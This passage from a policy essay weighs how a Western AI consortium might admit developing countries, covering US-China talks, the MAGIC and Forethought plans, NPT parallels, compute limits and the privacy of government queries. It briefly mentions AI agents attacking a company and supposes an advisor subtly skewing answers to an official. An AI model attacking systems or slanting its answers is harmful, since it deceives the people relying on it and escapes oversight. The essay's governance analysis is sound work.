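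The incident channel comes closer to what is needed. If it had existed in July, and OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, American officials could have told Beijing that the attack wasn't a government operation. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also don't define a serious incident, so each government could decide that an embarrassing one didn't qualify.

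Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement as Bessent described it might allow a general to approve an AI advisor's plan in ten seconds.

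The summit didn't end the competition. Three days earlier, the United States had announced the new chip rule, and China had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Trump told reporters that the two countries would set up some "joint guardrails". In Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

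United Daily News reported that the next round of the US-China dialogue would take place on 27 November. In a column published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared minimum requirements would make it harder for either side to win members with looser rules. They would also slow developers on both sides by a similar amount, so neither side would have to give up much of its position in the race.

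Developing countries have no announced role in the dialogue or the incident channel. If an advisor's failure damaged a bank in Nairobi, the two governments could warn each other within the hour while Kenya's government learned of it only from the press.

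## Whether admitting developing countries would work better

A Western consortium could give Kenya those warnings directly, along with access to the advisor and some say in its rules. Most plans researchers have drafted for sharing control of advanced AI offer states outside the founding group more access and money than votes. Such terms would add fairly little risk for the consortium, but they would compete with a rival's offer only if the consortium couldn't easily withdraw them.

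### What the plans give states outside the founding group

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes four bodies that could exist separately or together:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and opportunities. Outsiders would get its reports, and ideally places for their experts, but no AI.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states meet them and perhaps check that they do. States that took part might get AI or computing power as a reward.
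- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it at fair prices, with training and infrastructure. It is the only one of the four whose main job is access.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers models and computing power. A developing country would benefit mostly from the published results.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much stricter arrangement in which one secure institution would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and signatories would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Every signatory would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. But only some signatories would take part in the most advanced research, and the consortium would vet the findings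 from that research before sharing them, even with signatories. States that refused to sign would face export controls on AI chips. Hausenloy and colleagues want an early promise that all nations can join, but they set out no voting rule, so a small state couldn't tell how much say membership would give it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most exact terms. It covers more than an advisor, since it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan borrows Intelsat's weighted voting. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Other states and companies could buy 23%, though companies couldn't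 vote. The remaining 10% would be for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked a member or, without permission, trained a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations.

A non-member in good standing would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the project won't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of that 10%. Only members could buy frontier chips such as Nvidia's H100. As a non-member, Zambia could follow every rule and still lose the right to buy chips it can buy now.

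Half of the reserved equity would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to their populations. Suppose 150 countries with 6 billion people qualify, and the project pays out $1 trillion a year in profit. A country of 60 million people would receive about $830 million a year, or $14 per person. A country of 1 million would receive about $340 million, or $340 per person.

Neither would get a seat on the board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether a country is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Since the founders would hold 67% of the equity, they could pass anything they all agreed on. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way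 to get meaningful international control.

Forethought's good-standing test does have one advantage for developing countries, because it depends on how a state behaves. Ethiopia might pass it more easily than a test of democratic values. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs like GPAI, whose members share political values, with WAICO, which is open to all.

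Other plans start with both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes pooling resources so that other countries could benefit without their own programmes. OpenAI has backed a global AI body that would be led by the United States and include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and NATO's members sign an agreement and expects them to press others to sign. A joint plan could end the most dangerous race, but developing countries could no longer use one supplier's offer to bargain with the other.

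The G7, a group of rich democracies, has considered a narrower kind of admission. While the American order of June 2026 was in force, G7 leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use US frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Dennis and colleagues suggest that frontier states could offer access in exchange for safety commitments, as states have done with nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and provided for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article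 VI committed all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Inspectors could check whether the non-nuclear states kept their promises, but Article VI set no deadline or number of warheads to check. The world still had about 12,000 nuclear warheads in 2025, down from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, and most were Russian or American. Many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain.

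Developing countries also complain that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts technology that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them. In 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main restrictions, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty. This gave India access to civil nuclear trade without the promise to forgo nuclear weapons that other countries had made to get it.

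The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term was 25 years, so the non-nuclear states could threaten not to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, alongside a commitment to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the ban has still not come into force, and the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to withhold renewal.

They still had good reason to keep the treaty, because each was safer if its neighbours had no bomb. A similar treaty for AI would give most developing countries less of that benefit, since few of their neighbours could build a frontier model anyway.

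### What developing countries could promise in return

Most developing countries would give up little by accepting Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ calculations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 billion. India's subsidised pool of about 18,000 chips would take more than four years to complete it, even if every chip were an H100.

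MAGIC's 2023 limit is a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ calculations. A run of that size would cost about $1.4 million, and India's pool could finish it in under two days. Training the model DeepSeek built R1 on took about three times that many calculations, by the usual estimate. If China signed, developing countries would lose their supply of new open models of that size. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit as algorithms improve, so signatories would give up more over time.

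States that can't train frontier models can still make useful promises to the consortium. Malaysia could promise to stop smugglers from passing on chips, and any country with a large data centre could promise to let inspectors check what its customers train. These promises would be worth more to the consortium than a poor country's promise not to train frontier models, which it can't afford to do anyway.

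### What would make the offer competitive

A ministry can already download a Chinese model, keep it indefinitely and question it in private. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice between open-weight Chinese models and proprietary American ones as difficult. To compete, the consortium would have to be enough more useful than a downloaded model to justify a state's dependence on it, and protect the state from the dangers of that dependence.

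Whether a state gets enough use of the advisor depends on which kinds of questions it can ask, as well as how many. Suppose full use of the Western advisor is worth 100 a year to a state, with 40 coming from medicine and farming and 60 from negotiations over trade, debt and mining. A rival's weaker system answers every kind of question and is worth 50. If the consortium refuses to answer questions about negotiations, its offer is worth only 40, less than the rival's, even though its advisor is better at every task.

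Price matters too. Dennis and colleagues calculated that one person's moderate use of an advanced model through a programming interface cost about $18 a month in early 2025. That was about 17% of Ethiopia's monthly output per person. ICT4Peace (2026) recommends aid packages that treat computing power as infrastructure, along with a "funded seat at the table" for developing countries.

If a state can at first only use the AI, it needs a date by which it will get more. The terms in Forethought's draft treaty are temporary and would give way to permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the draft doesn't specify what outsiders will get then. If talks on the permanent terms fail, the temporary ones would probably continue, which would benefit the founders.

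The consortium could reverse that default. For example, outsiders' share of the votes could rise from 10% to 25% on the agreed date unless the outsiders accepted something else. The founders would then have to make them an offer to avoid the change. A rule that let two-thirds of the votes postpone the date would defeat the purpose, because the founders already have two-thirds and could postpone it on their own. Five years may also be too long if the leader's advantage keeps growing.

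A state also needs to know when the consortium may cut it off. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department lifted the June controls but kept the power to withdraw access. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the controls were "inaugurating an era" of weaponizing American AI against traditional allies. If an ally such as Germany can't rely on American models, a developing country such as Zambia would be unwise to rely on them.

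The consortium could list the grounds for withdrawal and require a year's notice except in emergencies. An emergency suspension could lapse after 14 days unless a panel that included user states approved an extension. Under that rule, the US government would have needed the panel's approval for the last four days of the 18-day standoff over Anthropic's models.

A company can't promise this by itself, since its government can override the contract. The United States would have to accept the rule in a treaty, which it could still break. Finke points out that a reputation for keeping agreements is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to trade with each other, which is uncertain. A state should therefore keep an open-weight model running even if the promises look good.

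### What a state's questions reveal

The operator of an advisor can learn what a government plans and what it would accept by reading its questions. In the earlier trade-talks example, one government would secretly accept anything above 30. If it asks the advisor whether 32 would cover its lost customs revenue, anyone with the record can see how little it might take. A central bank that asks how a 15% devaluation would affect fuel prices reveals that it may be considering one, which currency traders would pay a great deal to know. Follow-up questions reveal more, because they show which answers worried the person asking.

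The timing of questions is informative even if the operator never reads them. Suppose a central bank has a 2% chance of devaluing in any given week, and its staff send a burst of late-night questions in 80% of the weeks before a devaluation and in 5% of other weeks. An operator that sees such a burst can raise its estimate of the chance of a devaluation from 2% to about 25%.

An operator that knows who is asking could also adjust the answers. It might give a Zambian official a slightly lower estimate of what a copper mine is worth, and the official would have little chance of noticing.

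The operator could delete every record immediately, but then nobody could detect a government that spread a weapons project over fifty harmless-looking questions. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days for a similar reason. A compromise would be to run the advisor and an automatic filter on hardware that hides conversations from the operator. If the filter flagged a conversation, a panel that included states that use the advisor would decide whether investigators could read it.

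This arrangement would not hide the timing of questions, and users would have to trust the hardware maker. A shared relay could mix questions from many governments to hide who sent each one. This would work for a question about malaria, but the content of a question about Zambia's copper royalties would reveal who sent it.

Without such protection, a careful ministry would put its most sensitive questions to an open-weight model on its own machines, even though those would often be the questions where the advisor's better answers would help most. A Chinese advisor running on Chinese servers would have the same problem, so the consortium that solved it first would gain an advantage.

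### Whether members should be free to join a rival

The best reason to bar members from joining a rival is that they might pass it the advisor's answers in bulk, which the rival could use as training data. But a ban would make membership less attractive. Suppose the Western offer is worth 60 a year to a state, the rival's is worth 40, and both together are worth 75. If the state can have both, it would pay up to 35 to add the Western offer to the rival's. If it must choose, it would pay only up to 20 for the Western offer. And if it thought a Western cut-off likely enough to reduce the value of that offer to 35, it would choose the rival.

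States that rely on the United States for defence and get little from China are the most likely to accept a ban. Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan would probably refuse, since their policy is to deal with both sides. Brookings argues that middle powers should concentrate their joint AI efforts on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost. Depending on a single foreign supplier would also be most dangerous in those uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle powers build frontier AI together instead.

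Even close American allies have resisted this kind of pressure. In 2015 Britain decided to join the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank despite American objections, and it stayed in the World Bank. It has about 3% of the votes in the Asian bank, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The United States also wanted to keep a rule in Intelsat's first agreements against separate satellite systems, but according to MacAskill and Hadshar, the permanent agreements replaced it with a procedure for setting up such systems.

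Under Forethought's plan, countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. This could create a ban without stating one, much as the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues could. If China were not in good standing, developing countries would lose their alternative supplier and need much stronger guarantees against being cut off.

A narrower clause would deal with the leak directly. Members would promise not to hand over answers in bulk or help anyone train a model on them, but could still join WAICO and use Chinese systems. Brazil could accept that without changing its foreign policy. The operator would have trouble proving a breach if it couldn't read members' questions, although unusually heavy use would be a warning sign.

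### What admission would cost

A new member might misuse the advisor. Suppose the consortium admits 100 governments, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of attempting something catastrophic. If the advisor runs on the consortium's machines and its guardrail stops nine attempts in ten, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a year is about 5%. If every government has the weights and can remove the guardrail, the chance is about 39%. Refusing these governments wouldn't eliminate the risk, because some of them would get a rival's advisor, perhaps one with looser rules.

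Every additional copy of the model also gives thieves another target. Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, so that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock them. If a thief has a 10% chance of stealing any given part, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least six is about 1 in 16,000. If each of the nine countries held a full copy instead, the chance of getting at least one would be 61%. The 1 in 16,000 figure is too optimistic, because a data centre has to unlock the model to run it, and a thief could attack there.

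Admitting users without giving them the weights creates no new copies to steal, but it adds accounts through which someone could collect answers and train an imitation. Limiting the number of questions would make imitation harder, though too low a limit would leave members with too little access to benefit them.

More members can also slow safety decisions. If each member has a 95% chance of agreeing to an urgent shutdown within a day, nine members will agree unanimously 63% of the time and forty only 13% of the time. Forethought's plan would give every founder access to switches that shut down the data centres. That could make a shutdown quick, but it would also create more ways for users to lose service. If any of nine founders could act alone and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, users would face about a 9% chance of an interruption that year.

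The table shows how the costs depend on what outsiders receive.

| Cost | Use only | Use and a vote, but no veto | Use, weights and a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a member | Moderate; the guardrail still applies | Moderate, if outsiders can't loosen the guardrail alone | High; a member can remove the guardrail |
| Theft of the weights | No extra copies | No extra copies | Many extra copies |
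| Imitation from answers | Some risk | Some risk | Unnecessary, since members have the model |
| Slower safety decisions | Almost none | A little, when founders disagree | Severe, if a shutdown needs everyone's consent |

Withholding the model weights and the veto therefore removes most of the risk of theft and delay, but much less of the risk of misuse. Developing countries might accept such terms. They have often objected to weighted voting, but Forethought notes that some supported it in development banks, where they stood to gain loans. In the International Seabed Authority, by contrast, developing members refused weighted voting, and the United States never joined.

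Outsiders could still have a veto over a few matters that never come up in an emergency. The consortium might need their consent to shorten the notice period for withdrawal or to give investigators wider access to their questions. Such a veto would protect them from the consortium without slowing a shutdown.
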